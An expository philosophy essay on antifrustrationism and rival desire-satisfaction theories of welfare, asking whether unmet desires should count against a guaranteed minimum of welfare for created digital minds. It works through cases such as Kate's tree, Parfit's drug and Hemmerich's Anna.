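# Antifrustrationism and whether unfulfilled desires count against a created mind's minimum welfare

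## Desires, welfare and the idea of a guaranteed minimum

Antifrustrationism is the view that a frustrated desire is bad, but a fulfilled desire is no better than having had no desire at all. The philosopher Christoph Fehige named and defended it in 1998, in a debate about the morality of bringing people into existence. The view matters to that debate because someone who never exists has no desires to frustrate. A related problem arises for artificial minds, whose desires their makers might choose. Makers should arguably guarantee every such mind a minimum of welfare, but it is unclear whether that minimum would have to rule out unmet desires.

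Suppose an engineer builds a mind that composes music. The mind wants, as an end in itself, for someone to listen to one of its pieces someday, and it assumes that people do. It is absorbed in its work and feels content for as long as it runs, but nobody ever plays any of its music. Has the engineer failed it?

### Three accounts of welfare

Whether unfulfilled desires count against a created mind's minimum welfare depends on what makes a life go well for the one who lives it, which philosophers call welfare or well-being. Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of welfare into three kinds, and most later writers have kept his categories.

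Hedonists identify welfare with the balance of pleasure over pain. By that measure the composer had a good life and the engineer is not at fault. Desire theorists hold that it is good for a being to get what it wants and bad for it not to, which is how Chris Heathwood states the simplest version in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. Stronger desires count for more, whether or not they are fulfilled. The composer wanted a listener and did not get one, which on this account was bad for it. Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for us whatever we want. Parfit's examples include knowledge and the development of one's abilities among the goods, and being deceived among the bads. A list theorist would probably find the composer's case mixed, since it developed its talents a great deal but had a false belief about something it cared about.

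Philosophers developed these accounts mainly with humans in mind. Still, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being*, the most common view is that a single account covers every individual whose life can go well or badly, including animals and perhaps AI systems. Some philosophers think that humans and non-humans need different accounts. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) applies all three accounts to minds that run on computers and concludes that such minds could do extremely well under each of them.

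The best-known reason for leaving hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would feed you whatever experiences you valued most for the rest of your life, without your knowing that you were on it. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in. Somebody who wants to write a great novel wants to write one, and the machine supplies only the impression of having done so. Parfit mentions a less fanciful case. Near the end of his life Freud refused pain-killing drugs, because he preferred thinking in torment to a confused euphoria. The euphoria would have been more pleasant, and it is hard to insist that Freud was therefore mistaken about his own good. (Parfit uses the case to illustrate a modified hedonism, on which the better state of mind is the one the person prefers. But that is already a long step towards desires.)

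The usual complaint against objective lists is that they count things as benefiting people who don't care about them. Fehige and Ulla Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, ask why a job would benefit somebody who had fully pictured it and its consequences and remained indifferent. They think the person's attitude determines whether there is a benefit in such cases, and that a theorist may as well say so. Economists had a more practical motive for turning to preferences, because pleasure is private and hard to measure, whereas choices reveal preferences that an economist can rank.

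These arguments don't settle the matter. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician whose overriding wish is to count blades of grass, and a desire theorist seems to have to accept that counting grass may be the best life for her. The Stanford entry raises a more general worry, drawing on a line of Aristotle's. We want to write a great novel because we think doing so would be good, so it seems backwards to say that it is good because we want it. Anyone who finds this decisive will give unmet desires less weight in a minimum, but may still give them some, since a list of what makes a life good can include getting what one wants.

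### Wanting and getting

How much frustration exists depends on how readily we attribute desires. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on whenever the temperature drops, and in a loose sense it "wants" 20 degrees. If that were enough for a desire, a thermostat in a draughty house would count as a frustrated being every cold night.

Fehige and Wessels describe two families of definitions of desire. On the first, based on action, you want something if you would try to get it in appropriate circumstances. On the second, based on feeling, you want something to be the case if, other things being equal, the thought of it would make you happy or enthusiastic, or fill you with yearning. They don't claim that either is the only correct concept, but they suggest that the second may well be better for moral purposes. On that approach, nobody has a moral reason to bring something about if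 the thought of it would arouse no longing or pleasure.

A desire in this sense is an attitude towards some state of affairs *p*. To desire *p* is to be disposed, other things being equal, to feel pleasure or longing at a clear view of *p*, for *p*'s own sake. Because a desire is a disposition, it persists while the feeling is absent. The composer still wants a listener even when it is absorbed in a fugue and not thinking about listeners.

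The words "for *p*'s own sake" exclude things wanted purely as means. Heathwood's example is a woman who wants snow only because she has a skiing trip planned. She has to cancel the trip, so when it then snows, the snow does her no good. He adds that the restriction may exclude too much, because a father who hopes to see top marks on his son's report card plausibly gains something when they arrive, even if he wants them only for what they will lead to.

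In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), Heathwood later drew a similar distinction between what a person is merely disposed to try to get and what genuinely attracts them. An addict may go to great lengths for a drug that holds no real appeal, and people sometimes do their duty reluctantly. They want these things in the behavioural sense, but it is doubtful that getting them is a benefit.

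Shulman and Bostrom use a less demanding notion of preference. They treat preferences as abstract entities that help to explain the behaviour of intelligent, goal-directed processes, so they can attribute preferences to digital minds without first deciding whether a machine can be conscious. Simple devices then become a problem. They note that some schemes for giving every agent's preferences an equal say could give a digital thermostat the same weight as a psychologically complex mind. The feeling-based definition excludes the thermostat, but it may also exclude a sophisticated machine that plans and argues and feels nothing, and some people will think that this prejudges an open question. Fehige and Wessels see nothing wrong with shaping the concept of a preference in this way to make the moral doctrine plausible, but they think it unfair to leave the concept unstated.

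So feeling is part of wanting something, but fulfilment doesn't depend on it. A desire that *p* counts as fulfilled if *p* is the case and as frustrated if not, whether or not the desirer ever finds out. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of wanting to have climbed Everest, rather than merely to believe that you have. Fulfilment and good feeling can each occur without the other. The composer feels content but does not have the listener. Fehige and Wessels mention the reverse, a person who desperately wants a job, gets it, and finds their days no happier than before.

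A wish that something happen someday is not frustrated just because it hasn't happened yet. The composer's wish, for example, is frustrated only once nobody can play the music any more. Desire theorists disagree about whether a frustrated desire can make a mind's life worse if the frustration never affects its experience.

### What a floor requires

A welfare floor is a level of welfare that a maker must guarantee to every mind it creates for creating that mind to be permissible. This differs considerably from the utilitarian idea that the only moral requirement is to maximize total welfare. Fehige and Wessels describe the general structure when they discuss whether morality demands too much. One can pick an outcome and require an agent only to bring about something at least as good. Doing better would be admirable but optional.

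A welfare floor applies this kind of threshold to each mind separately. Suppose the floor is 10 and an engineer plans to build two minds. One plan gives each mind 12, and another gives one mind 60 and the other 4. The unequal plan has the larger total, 64 against 24, so someone maximising total welfare would prefer it. The floor forbids it because one mind's gains cannot make up for the other's shortfall. The floor permits the equal plan, even if the engineer could easily have given each mind 30. It also permits building nothing, since then no mind falls below 10.

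One obvious place to set the minimum is the point below which a life is worse for the being than no life at all, as when someone is in terrible agony and will remain in it. The minimum could also be much higher.

Different minds turn the same resources into very different amounts of welfare, which is a problem for a floor stated in memory, electricity or running time, even though these are easy to count. Shulman and Bostrom expect that many digital minds will cost far less to sustain than a human being, and that some could live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. An allowance of electricity that is lavish for one design might leave another miserable. A floor in resources can be a useful rule of thumb, but setting it requires working out what the resources do for the minds in question, and that takes a measure of welfare.

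Existing rules for animals show that whether a mind meets a welfare minimum can depend on what is measured. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, describes British regulation of animal experiments, which requires a licence and a cost-benefit assessment for each project. Researchers must also look for ways to replace animals, use fewer of them, and refine their methods to limit pain and distress and improve the animals' welfare. He suggests that something similar might guide research on digital creatures. He also counts preferences that can be frustrated or fulfilled among the signs that a being matters morally. Yet an inspector who looked mainly for pain and distress would readily pass the composer.

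### Why creation makes the choice hard

Parents influence what their children will want through upbringing and example, but the results are unreliable. The maker of a digital mind might be able to specify its wants directly. The engineer could have prevented the composer's frustration by finding a listener or by leaving out the wish for one.

Changing the desires of someone who already exists looks sinister. Fehige and Wessels ask whether someone who aims to satisfy her preferences would have to welcome being brainwashed into loving every feature of the world as it is, including murder. It is harder to object on the same grounds to choosing a new mind's desires, because it has no earlier ones for its maker to override. Shulman and Bostrom still see a possible objection to the procedure itself when a maker engineers a mind's preferences specifically so that it will consent to the arrangement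 it is born into.

The maker's control is also incomplete. The engineer can play the pieces to visitors but cannot make them listen, and the composer may come to want things that nobody planned. A maker is therefore more responsible for a created mind's desires than any parent is for a child's, but can only partly ensure that those desires are fulfilled.

The choice of measure will therefore affect what people build. If the floor is a level of pleasure, an easy way to comply is to make minds that stay content whatever happens to them, and the composer would count as an example of good practice. If the floor is about desires, an easy way to comply is to make minds that want very little, or that want what is already the case, such as Shulman and Bostrom's example of a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. A floor based on a list of objective goods is harder to meet so easily, though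 someone has to decide what goes on the list.

Many people will feel that a maker could give a created mind a minimum level of pleasure or desire satisfaction and still have done something wrong. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, in *Digital Minds*, describe the worry about sophisticated conscious beings who enthusiastically consent to serve humans as "willing thralls". Human practice offers limited guidance here, and Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn against simply applying current human norms to such different beings.

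Someone who says that the engineer failed the composer could mean several things. The weakest claim is that the lack of a listener was bad for the composer. Even a desire theorist can deny this. In *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?*, Anthony Kelley argues that even if getting what you want is good for you, it doesn't follow that not getting it is bad for you.

If it was bad, we still have to ask how bad it was in total, given the rest of the life. Most desire theorists would weigh the composer's fulfilled desires against the frustrated one. An antifrustrationist cannot, because on that view fulfilled desires add nothing good to the life.

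Agreeing on how much an unfulfilled desire harms a created mind would not settle whether a guaranteed minimum must forbid that harm. Minimum standards often allow things that are plainly bad for those they protect. British rules on animal research, for example, require scientists to minimise pain but still allow painful experiments.

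## Why an extra satisfied desire may be worth no more than no desire

Suppose the engineer cannot find the composer a listener and tries to make up for this by giving it an extra desire that is already satisfied. Whether this helps the composer depends on how having a satisfied desire compares with having no desire. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) assumed that the value of a world depends only on the preferences it contains and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. He argued that, other things being equal, having a satisfied desire is just as good as having no desire.

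The words "other things being equal" exclude the side effects that a new desire usually has. A new desire may get someone out of the house, be pleasant to satisfy, or compete with older desires for time and money. An antifrustrationist can agree that such effects often make a new desire worth having, while claiming that satisfying the desire adds no further value.

### Two ways of valuing the same three states

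Let *s* be the strength of a desire. A person may have the desire satisfied, have it frustrated, or not have it. With the absence of the desire set at zero, the values to her are as follows.

| State | Antifrustrationism | Orexigenicism |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied desire | 0 | +*s* |
| No desire | 0 | 0 |
| Frustrated desire | −*s* | −*s* |

Fehige and Wessels call the view that gaining an extra satisfied desire makes a life better "orexigenicism". (In medicine, an orexigenic drug stimulates the appetite.) It is close to the standard view among desire theorists. Skow's *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* gives the usual formula, in which someone's welfare at a given moment is the total intensity of her satisfied desires minus the total intensity of her frustrated ones.

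Orexigenicism and antifrustrationism assign different welfare scores, but they rank outcomes in the same order as long as nobody gains or loses a desire. Suppose Ben wants to visit Lisbon, with strength 5, and to learn the cello, with strength 3. If he gets both, his welfare is 8 under orexigenicism and 0 under antifrustrationism. If he gets only Lisbon, the scores are 2 and −3. If he gets only the cello, they are −2 and −5, and if he gets neither, both are −8.

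This holds in general. Write *T* for the total strength of someone's desires and *F* for the strength of the frustrated ones. The satisfied ones then have strength *T* − *F*, so welfare is

- (*T* − *F*) − *F* = *T* − 2*F* under orexigenicism, and
- −*F* under antifrustrationism.

If *T* is fixed, both figures fall as *F* rises, so the best outcome on either view is the one with the least frustration. The two views also imply the same choices between gambles, because *T* − 2*F* is −*F* doubled and shifted by a constant.

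The two views disagree when *T* can change. Suppose Ben would otherwise get both Lisbon and the cello, but somebody can give him a passion for stamps, with strength 10, and satisfy it, though he would then lose the cello lessons. Orexigenicism counts this as an improvement, from 8 to 12. Antifrustrationism counts it as a loss, from 0 to −3, because Ben now has a frustrated desire and satisfying the new one doesn't make up for it. Many people will side with the antifrustrationist here, since the scheme overrides what Ben wants by making him want something else.

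Antifrustrationism seems less plausible under other changes to *T*. Suppose Ben has been to Lisbon but has never had a cello lesson. Lessons would satisfy his old wish, but they would also give him a desire of strength 4 to play in an orchestra that will never accept him. According to orexigenicism, he should take the lessons because they would raise his welfare from 2 to 4, but according to antifrustrationism, he should not, because they would lower it from −3 to −4.

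The views also differ on the value of getting rid of a frustrated desire. Under orexigenicism, satisfying the desire raises a person's welfare by 2*s*, while removing it adds only *s*. Under antifrustrationism, both add *s*, so her welfare is the same whether she gets what she wants or stops wanting it.

The engineer's remedy is to give the composer an extra, satisfied desire. If the unmet wish for a listener has strength 10 and the added wish has strength 15, then, counting only these two desires, the composer's welfare rises from −10 to +5 under orexigenicism but stays at −10 under antifrustrationism. The altered composer, which still has no listener, would therefore meet a welfare floor of zero on the first view but not on the second.

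### Kate's tree and Parfit's drug

Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, reports an example that Fehige used against orexigenicism. Suppose we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. It is hard to believe that we have done her a favour. Yet she has a new, satisfied desire, so under orexigenicism she gains +*s*. The antifrustrationist figure of 0 seems much closer to the truth.

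An older case of Parfit's raises the same problem on a larger scale. Somebody injects a woman with a drug whose only effect is that she wakes each morning with a strong desire for more of it. She always has a supply and can satisfy the desire at once. Parfit thought it implausible that the injection benefits her. On the standard formula, though, it gives her 365 strong satisfied desires a year, and if they are strong enough, they could make up for failure in most of what she cared about before.

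The desires in these cases are peculiar, which leaves an orexigenicist some room to reply. The woman on the drug may be like Heathwood's addict, who pursues a drug without being genuinely attracted to it. If so, satisfying her desire would not benefit her. This reply works less well for Kate, because she can hardly be disposed to do much about a tree that is already red, and her pill might make her excited at the thought of it. Parfit considered a different restriction, which counts only desires about one's life as a whole, or about some part of it considered as a whole. Someone might want the drug each morning and still prefer, looking at her life overall, not to be an addict.

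Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, looks for desires that get past restrictions of this kind. Gertrude turns 80 and forms a desire to live past 70. The desire is about her own life as a whole, many sensible people have one like it, and she would keep it if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. It is satisfied as soon as she forms it, so orexigenicism implies that her welfare rises at that moment, whether or not she feels glad or grateful to have lived so long. If she then forms desires to live past 65, past 60 and past 55, orexigenicism implies that her welfare rises each time, which is absurd.

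An orexigenicist could refuse to count desires that are already satisfied when they arise. Hemmerich objects with the example of Dorothy, who strongly desires to live past 50. Under this restriction, her desire counts if she forms it one second before she turns 50, but not if she forms it as she turns 50. It is hard to see why that second should matter to how well her life goes.

Gertrude's case is stronger evidence than Kate's because nobody has tampered with Gertrude's mind and she wants something ordinary, but it is still somewhat artificial. On the feeling-based definition of desire, wanting to have lived past 70 involves being disposed to take pleasure in the thought of it. If Gertrude has that thought and is pleased, she may well be better off, but the pleasure could be the reason. To test orexigenicism, we have to imagine that the thought never occurs to her, and intuitions about desires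 that never come to mind seem less reliable than intuitions about desires that play a part in people's lives.

### The friend with a new hobby

The main case on the other side is much more familiar. Heathwood points out that introducing a friend to a hobby or a dish that she will come to love seems to benefit her. She didn't want it before, and now she wants it and has it. Dietz adds that something seems to be seriously lacking in the life of a person who doesn't care about much of anything. (He also thinks that orexigenicists can give a more robust account of why death is bad.)

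An antifrustrationist has a reasonable answer to the hobby case. People usually already want to enjoy their evenings, have something to talk about and avoid boredom. A friend who takes up climbing satisfies these desires better, so the hobby reduces existing frustration. To find out whether the new desire matters in itself, we would have to remove all of these benefits, including the fun. We would then have a person who acquires a desire to climb a certain rock and climbs it, without enjoying it or satisfying any earlier desire, which looks a lot like the case of Kate and her tree.

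The answer doesn't work for people who have few unmet desires to begin with. Hemmerich describes Anna, who has become depressed and lost all her desires except the desire to lie in bed all day, which she does. Antifrustrationism puts her welfare at zero, the highest score a life can have. Anna by hypothesis doesn't want to feel different. Real people with depression often desperately do, and an antifrustrationist can count that unmet desire as frustration. On this view, Anna's friends can't make her better off, because she has no unmet desires for them to satisfy, and giving her new desires and satisfying them adds nothing. Hemmerich suspects that any desire theory on which new satisfied desires have no value will have the same problem.

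This seems to be a real problem for antifrustrationism, at least if only desires matter to welfare. Someone who thinks that pleasure or achievement also makes a life good can say that Anna is missing those. Orexigenicism does somewhat better because it leaves room for Anna's life to improve, but it still gives her positive welfare for lying in bed.

Another, more theoretical complaint starts from the case where Kate takes her pill and the tree stays green. Most people would accept that the pill has harmed her a little, by giving her a wish that will go unmet. Dietz notes that this puts pressure on us to accept the symmetric claim that a new satisfied desire would make her better off.

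Antifrustrationists don't have to assume the asymmetry separately, however. Every desire theorist agrees that it is better for a desire to be satisfied than frustrated. If a satisfied desire is exactly as good as no desire, then a frustrated desire is worse than no desire, so the view implies that the pill is harmful when the tree is green. The dispute is entirely about the claim that a satisfied desire is exactly as good as no desire. The symmetry argument gives a reason to doubt that claim only if the badness of frustration requires satisfaction to be correspondingly good.

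*Conditional interests, asymmetries and EA priorities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that an extra satisfied desire might have no value because interests give us reasons to satisfy them but no reasons to create them. If Kate wishes the tree were red, her wish is a reason to paint it, but if she has no such wish, nothing about her gives us a reason to create one. Orexigenicists will fairly reply that this is roughly what they deny. Still, it fits the way people ordinarily treat one another's wants. We ask friends what they would like for their birthdays, and it would be strange to start by changing their tastes to suit what we already have.

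### Making desires satisfied and making satisfied desires

The political philosopher Brian Barry gave this ordinary attitude a slogan in 1989, in reply to Rawls. Rawls had objected that people who identify the good with satisfying desires must be ready to drop their convictions and loyalties whenever a different set would bring more satisfaction. Barry answered that this misreads such people, who think it good to satisfy the wants a person actually has. They can be "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires". Barry adapted this from Jan Narveson's saying about population, that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

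Dietz calls desire theories that fit Barry's slogan "reactive" because they hold that we benefit people by responding to desires they already have. "Proactive" theories, such as orexigenicism, imply that acquiring new satisfied desires benefits a person directly.

Kate's tree and Parfit's drug both support a reactive theory, and Dietz finds deeper attractions in it too. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, but the world is supposed to fit our desires. Someone who satisfies her desires by adjusting them to what the world already contains therefore seems to be cheating, much like someone who makes his beliefs true by rearranging the facts. Connie Rosati has similarly argued that what is good for a person has to suit her. A hypnotist who made a woman care about something would be changing her to suit it.

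A reactive theory is surprisingly hard to formulate. Dietz imagines a woman who is hypnotized into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*, and draws two principles from the case.

*Post-acquisition benefit* is the principle that if a person has already acquired a desire that *p*, then *p* benefits her. Once the woman wants the book, she is better off owning it, however she came to want it.

*Bystander benefit* concerns someone who knows that the hypnosis will happen but cannot prevent it. If the bystander knows that a person will acquire a desire that *p*, and makes it the case that *p*, the bystander benefits that person. For example, ordering the book today so that it arrives when she wants it is a kindness, even though she doesn't want it yet.

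Both are very plausible, and a reactive theorist has no obvious reason to deny them. Yet on the usual way of calculating welfare, they imply that the hypnotist can benefit the woman too. Suppose the desire has strength *s*. If getting the book benefits her because a satisfied desire is worth +*s* to her, then her lifetime welfare is higher by *s* with the hypnosis and the book than with neither. So creating a satisfied desire has benefited her, which is impossible on a reactive theory. A reactive theorist could avoid this result by leaving the desire out of the calculation, but then getting the book would not benefit her.

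Antifrustrationism removes the conflict. Before the hypnosis the woman is at 0. If she acquires the desire and never gets the book, she falls to −*s*, but if she gets it she returns to 0. The book is worth *s* to her once she wants it, and a bystander who orders it early saves her the same loss. But the hypnosis and the book together leave her where she started, so the hypnotist has done her no good. Peter Singer compared this to cancelling a debit in a ledger.

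Dietz grants that antifrustrationism makes sense of all this, but he thinks it is too pessimistic to accept, since it implies that even a perfectly satisfied life is no better for a person than never having been born. The reasons for wanting a reactive theory, such as respect for people's autonomy or the thought that the world should fit our desires, didn't seem pessimistic. If they commit us to that conclusion, he suggests, they may be less appealing than they looked.

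He also objects that antifrustrationism isn't really in the reactive spirit. A reactive theorist wants us to attend to whatever a person happens to want. Antifrustrationists instead hold that welfare consists in avoiding one state, frustration, whether or not the person has any view about frustration itself. In this respect the theory resembles a negative hedonism, on which pain is bad and pleasure is worth nothing.

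Hemmerich gives a case in which this second objection makes a practical difference. Beth is in prison and strongly desires to be free. She could try to escape through a tunnel, and would probably succeed. A fellow inmate offers her a pill that is certain to remove the desire forever. Apart from that desire, she would be about as frustrated outside as inside. Suppose the tunnel works nine times out of ten and her desire has strength *s*. Under antifrustrationism, the tunnel has an expected value of −0.1*s* and the pill has a value of 0, so Beth does better to take the pill. The same is true for any risk of failure. Under orexigenicism, the tunnel has an expected value of 0.8*s*, so it is much better than the pill.

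Somebody who cared about what Beth wants would help her with the tunnel. An antifrustrationist can reply that she would probably also want to keep her own mind, and that the pill would frustrate this desire. That may be enough to reverse the verdict in most realistic cases. But the objection to the pill then depends on Beth having this further desire, and the pill seems a poor substitute for freedom even if she doesn't. So antifrustrationism agrees with Barry about creating desires but departs from the spirit of his view about removing them.

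The other ways of building a reactive theory also have problems. We could ignore desires with a suspect origin, such as hypnosis, but then the woman would gain nothing from the book even after she had come to want it. If we ignored future desires, the bystander would not benefit her, and you would not benefit from saving money that you will want later but don't care about now.

Dietz constructs one more option, which he calls choice-relative desire satisfactionism. On this view, satisfying a desire counts as a benefit from an evaluator's perspective at a given time only if the desire's existence doesn't depend on what that evaluator does at that time. The hypnotist must therefore not count the desire's satisfaction as a benefit when deciding whether to create the desire, while the bystander may. Likewise, an engineer designing a mind would not count the satisfaction of desires she was about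 to install as a benefit, though she would have reason to satisfy them afterwards.

That sounds promising as a rule for makers, but it is an odd account of welfare. How well someone's life goes would depend on who is asking and when, even if every fact about the life were settled. The bystander could correctly say that the hypnosis plus the book made the woman better off, while the hypnotist could correctly deny it. Dietz doesn't recommend the view.

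Dale Dorsey has tried to keep the idea as a claim about reasons for action without changing the theory of welfare. In his example, an athlete can pursue Olympic-level ambitions with mixed success, or take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he easily will be. Dorsey accepts that the pill would give the man more welfare, but denies that he has a self-interested reason to take it. Dietz replies that if becoming content with shuffleboard would be a tragedy, as Dorsey says, then it is strange to insist that the man would be better off. Dietz concludes that every version of the reactive theory has significant drawbacks.

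### If the two states are incommensurate

On the views discussed so far, a satisfied desire is either better than no desire or equally good. The philosopher Toby Handfield proposes instead that, other things being equal, the two are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

The difference between equal and incommensurate states shows up when one of them improves slightly. Suppose Kate would also like a biscuit. If having the satisfied wish about the tree is exactly as good for her as not having it, then having the wish and a biscuit must be better than having neither. If the two states are incommensurate, adding a biscuit may not be enough to make the first one better. Similarly, someone who cannot rank a life as a lawyer against a life as a musician will usually still be unable to rank them if the law firm offers fifty dollars more.

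Incommensurability also weakens the argument above that a frustrated desire is worse than none. That argument assumes that a satisfied desire is better than a frustrated one and equal to none. If a satisfied desire is instead incommensurate with none, the inference fails, and a frustrated desire might be incommensurate with none as well. An antifrustrationist would then need a separate argument that Kate's pill harms her when the tree stays green. Dietz nonetheless counts Handfield among the defenders of a version of antifrustrationism.

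John Broome has raised a worry, which he calls greedy neutrality, about this general approach. Kate is worse off if she loses her biscuit. But if she also gains a satisfied wish about the tree, the result may be incommensurate with what she had before, and so no longer worse. Adding the wish was supposed to be neutral, yet it can stop the loss from making her worse off. Handfield argues that his own view avoids this worry.

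Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, accepts that incommensurability can help with problems about population, but argues that two populations don't become incommensurate merely because one contains more people. If the same is true of desires, Kate's having one more desire wouldn't be enough for incommensurability, and Handfield's answer would need to rest on something else about gaining a desire.

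The worry matters for a welfare floor because, if greedy neutrality applied to desires, an engineer could deprive the composer of a listener it would otherwise have had, add a satisfied wish about a red tree, and truthfully say that she had not made the composer worse off.

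## Whether an unmet desire harms when nothing is felt

Under both orexigenicism and antifrustrationism, the composer's unmet wish, which has strength 10, lowers the composer's welfare by 10. But the composer is content throughout and never learns that nobody listens, so many people will want to challenge that number before they argue about anything else.

Their challenge relies on the experience requirement, the claim that something can make a life better or worse for a being only if it affects that being's experience. In its strict form, it implies that two lives that feel exactly the same are equally good for those who live them. A second composer might have the same moods and beliefs as the first, but its pieces have thousands of devoted listeners that it never hears about. On the strict requirement, it is no better off than the first.

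The philosopher L. W. Sumner holds a looser version. He identifies well-being with authentic happiness, so happiness that depends on a mistake may be worth less. Both composers assume that people listen, but only the second is right, so Sumner could rank the second higher even though they feel the same.

On the opposing view, a frustrated desire can harm someone even if they never feel the frustration. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, defends an unrestricted version, on which every frustrated desire is bad for the person who has it. He borrows an example from Joel Feinberg in which Judy spends thirty years building up an institution. A month before she dies, it collapses and she is disgraced, but her friends hide the news and she never finds out.

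It seems reasonable to say that this made Judy's life worse. That judgement may come partly from imagining how she would have felt if she had known. But suppose Judy could have chosen at the outset between the institution flourishing and it failing without her knowledge. Even leaving aside the good the institution does for others, it would be strange to tell her that the choice made no difference to how well her own life would go.

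### Why fulfilment needs no felt extra

Fehige and Wessels side with Lukas on this point. One of their characters, Jeremy, imposes pleasant fantasies on other people. If only feelings count, it is hard to explain what his victims could complain about, and Nozick's experience machine raises the same difficulty. A desire theorist can say that the victims wanted something else.

A compromise view is that people benefit only when they get what they want and also feel something good. Fehige and Wessels reject theories of this kind, and another of their characters, a depressed physician called Mara, helps show why. Suppose Mara wants her patients to recover and they do, but her depression keeps her from taking any pleasure in it. On this view, getting what she most cares about has done nothing for her.

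Feelings still matter on Fehige and Wessels's account, because people want to feel good and a bad feeling frustrates that desire. Suppose Mara's wish for her patients' recovery has strength 8 and her wish to feel better has strength 9. Under antifrustrationism, her welfare is −9 if the patients recover and −17 if they don't, even if her mood is equally low in both cases.

The same method applies to false beliefs. Fehige and Wessels, in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, point out that people often want, for its own sake, not to be mistaken. A false belief can then be part of a harm as well as a cause of one. Suppose the composer wants not to be mistaken with strength 3 and not to grieve with strength 6. While it wrongly assumes that people listen, it is at −13. If the engineer tells it the truth, it stops being mistaken but starts to grieve, and falls to −16. On these numbers,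 silence is slightly better for the composer, but finding a listener would be far better than either.

This treatment of feelings makes misery bad only because the miserable person wants to feel otherwise, but severe depression may dull that want, as it did for Hemmerich's Anna. Several philosophers analyse pleasure and displeasure through desire, and they could reply that an unpleasant experience is simply one its subject wants to be rid of. Fehige and Wessels can hardly give that reply, because they are inclined to define desire through pleasure, and using both definitions would be circular.

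### The stranger on the train

If unfelt frustration counts, many things seem to count that shouldn't. In Parfit's example, you meet a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal, and you strongly want her to recover. You never meet again, and she later recovers without your knowing. If every fulfilled desire benefits the person who has it, her recovery made your life go better, which Parfit found implausible. Lukas gives examples of desires about even more remote facts, such as wanting the total number of atoms in the universe to be prime, or wanting Napoleon's favourite colour to have been blue.

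Antifrustrationism correctly implies that if the stranger recovers, you are at zero, the same as if you had caught a different train. But it also implies, wrongly, that if she dies, you are worse off by the full strength of your sympathy. Kind people would therefore be doing rather badly because of deaths they never hear about, and an antifrustrationist, unlike an orexigenicist, cannot offset these deaths with the recoveries.

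Lukas accepts that remote desires count. On his theory, the combination of the cure and your desire for it is good for you, which sounds slightly less odd than saying the cure itself is. Most desire theorists have instead looked for a way to restrict which desires count.

Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's own life, but he admitted that it is unclear which desires those are. Mark Overvold proposed a sharper test, on which a desire counts only if what is desired could not happen at a time when the desirer didn't exist. The stranger could recover after you had ceased to exist, so your wish for her recovery doesn't count. Neither does a sports fan's wish that her team win the championship, as Yu notes in *Hidden Desires*, although she seems to benefit when they win. The composer's wish wouldn't count either, since someone could listen to its music after the engineer had switched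 it off. A maker who adopted Overvold's test could ignore most of what a mind cares about in the world around it.

James Griffin would count only desires that involve a person's central ends. That excludes passing whims, but people can care strongly about remote matters.

Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, asks instead for whose sake someone has a desire. A parent can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own. You presumably wanted the stranger to recover for her sake, which would explain why her recovery doesn't benefit you. This answer is attractive for humans, who want many things for themselves. But if a maker built a mind that wanted everything for its users' sake, none of its unmet desires would count against its welfare.

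Heathwood restricts the theory to what genuinely attracts a person. Suppose you leave the last slice of pizza out of politeness, although it looks delicious. You did what you were most motivated to do, yet you seem to have given something up. Heathwood can explain this, because the pizza attracted you and the etiquette didn't. But his restriction still allows most remote desires, since people feel real warmth towards strangers, and an enthusiast might be thrilled by the thought of a prime number of atoms.

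### Requiring awareness

Another option is to count a desire only if the person knows whether it has been fulfilled. Your desire about the stranger then doesn't count, because you never hear what became of her. Yu distinguishes two versions of this view. Welfare might depend only on whether you believe you are getting what you want, or on both the facts and your beliefs, so that a frustrated desire harms you only if you also believe it is frustrated. The table shows what the composer's wish for a listener, at strength 10, would contribute to its welfare when nobody listens.

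| What counts | Composer believes it has a listener | Composer has no opinion | Composer knows it has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Beliefs only | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Facts and beliefs together | 0 | 0 | −10 |

These are orexigenicist figures, and an antifrustrationist would replace the +10 with 0. So an antifrustrationist who requires awareness in either way must give the deceived composer 0 for this wish, the best possible score. Makers could then meet a minimum welfare standard by keeping bad news from the minds they create.

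Yu has a good argument against both versions. Thomas Nagel described a businessman who is happy because he believes that his family and colleagues love and respect him, when in fact they despise him. Yu adds two men who want the same love and respect but have no opinion about whether they get it. One gets it and the other doesn't. The first man's life seems better, but a theory that requires beliefs can't account for the difference, because neither man has any. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a stricter condition, that you must know you are getting what you want while you still want it. This condition gives no credit for false beliefs, but it still implies that the luckier of Yu's two men gains nothing.

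Yu's own proposal is to keep the theory unrestricted and look for desires that the story leaves out. People usually want to know whether their desires are fulfilled. When the stranger recovers without your hearing of it, that desire goes unmet, which may be why you don't seem to have gained. This helps an orexigenicist, who can weigh the unmet desire against the fulfilled one. It makes the problem worse for an antifrustrationist, because meeting the stranger would now leave you below zero even if she recovered.

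Desires about what happens after death are remote in another way, and people disagree more about them. Nagel thought that carrying out a dead person's will could be good for that person. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, thinks that such benefits are impossible and that the experience requirement best explains why. But one can deny posthumous benefits and harms without accepting the requirement, by holding that only events during a person's life directly affect how well it went. Judy's ruin would still count, because it happened while she was alive.

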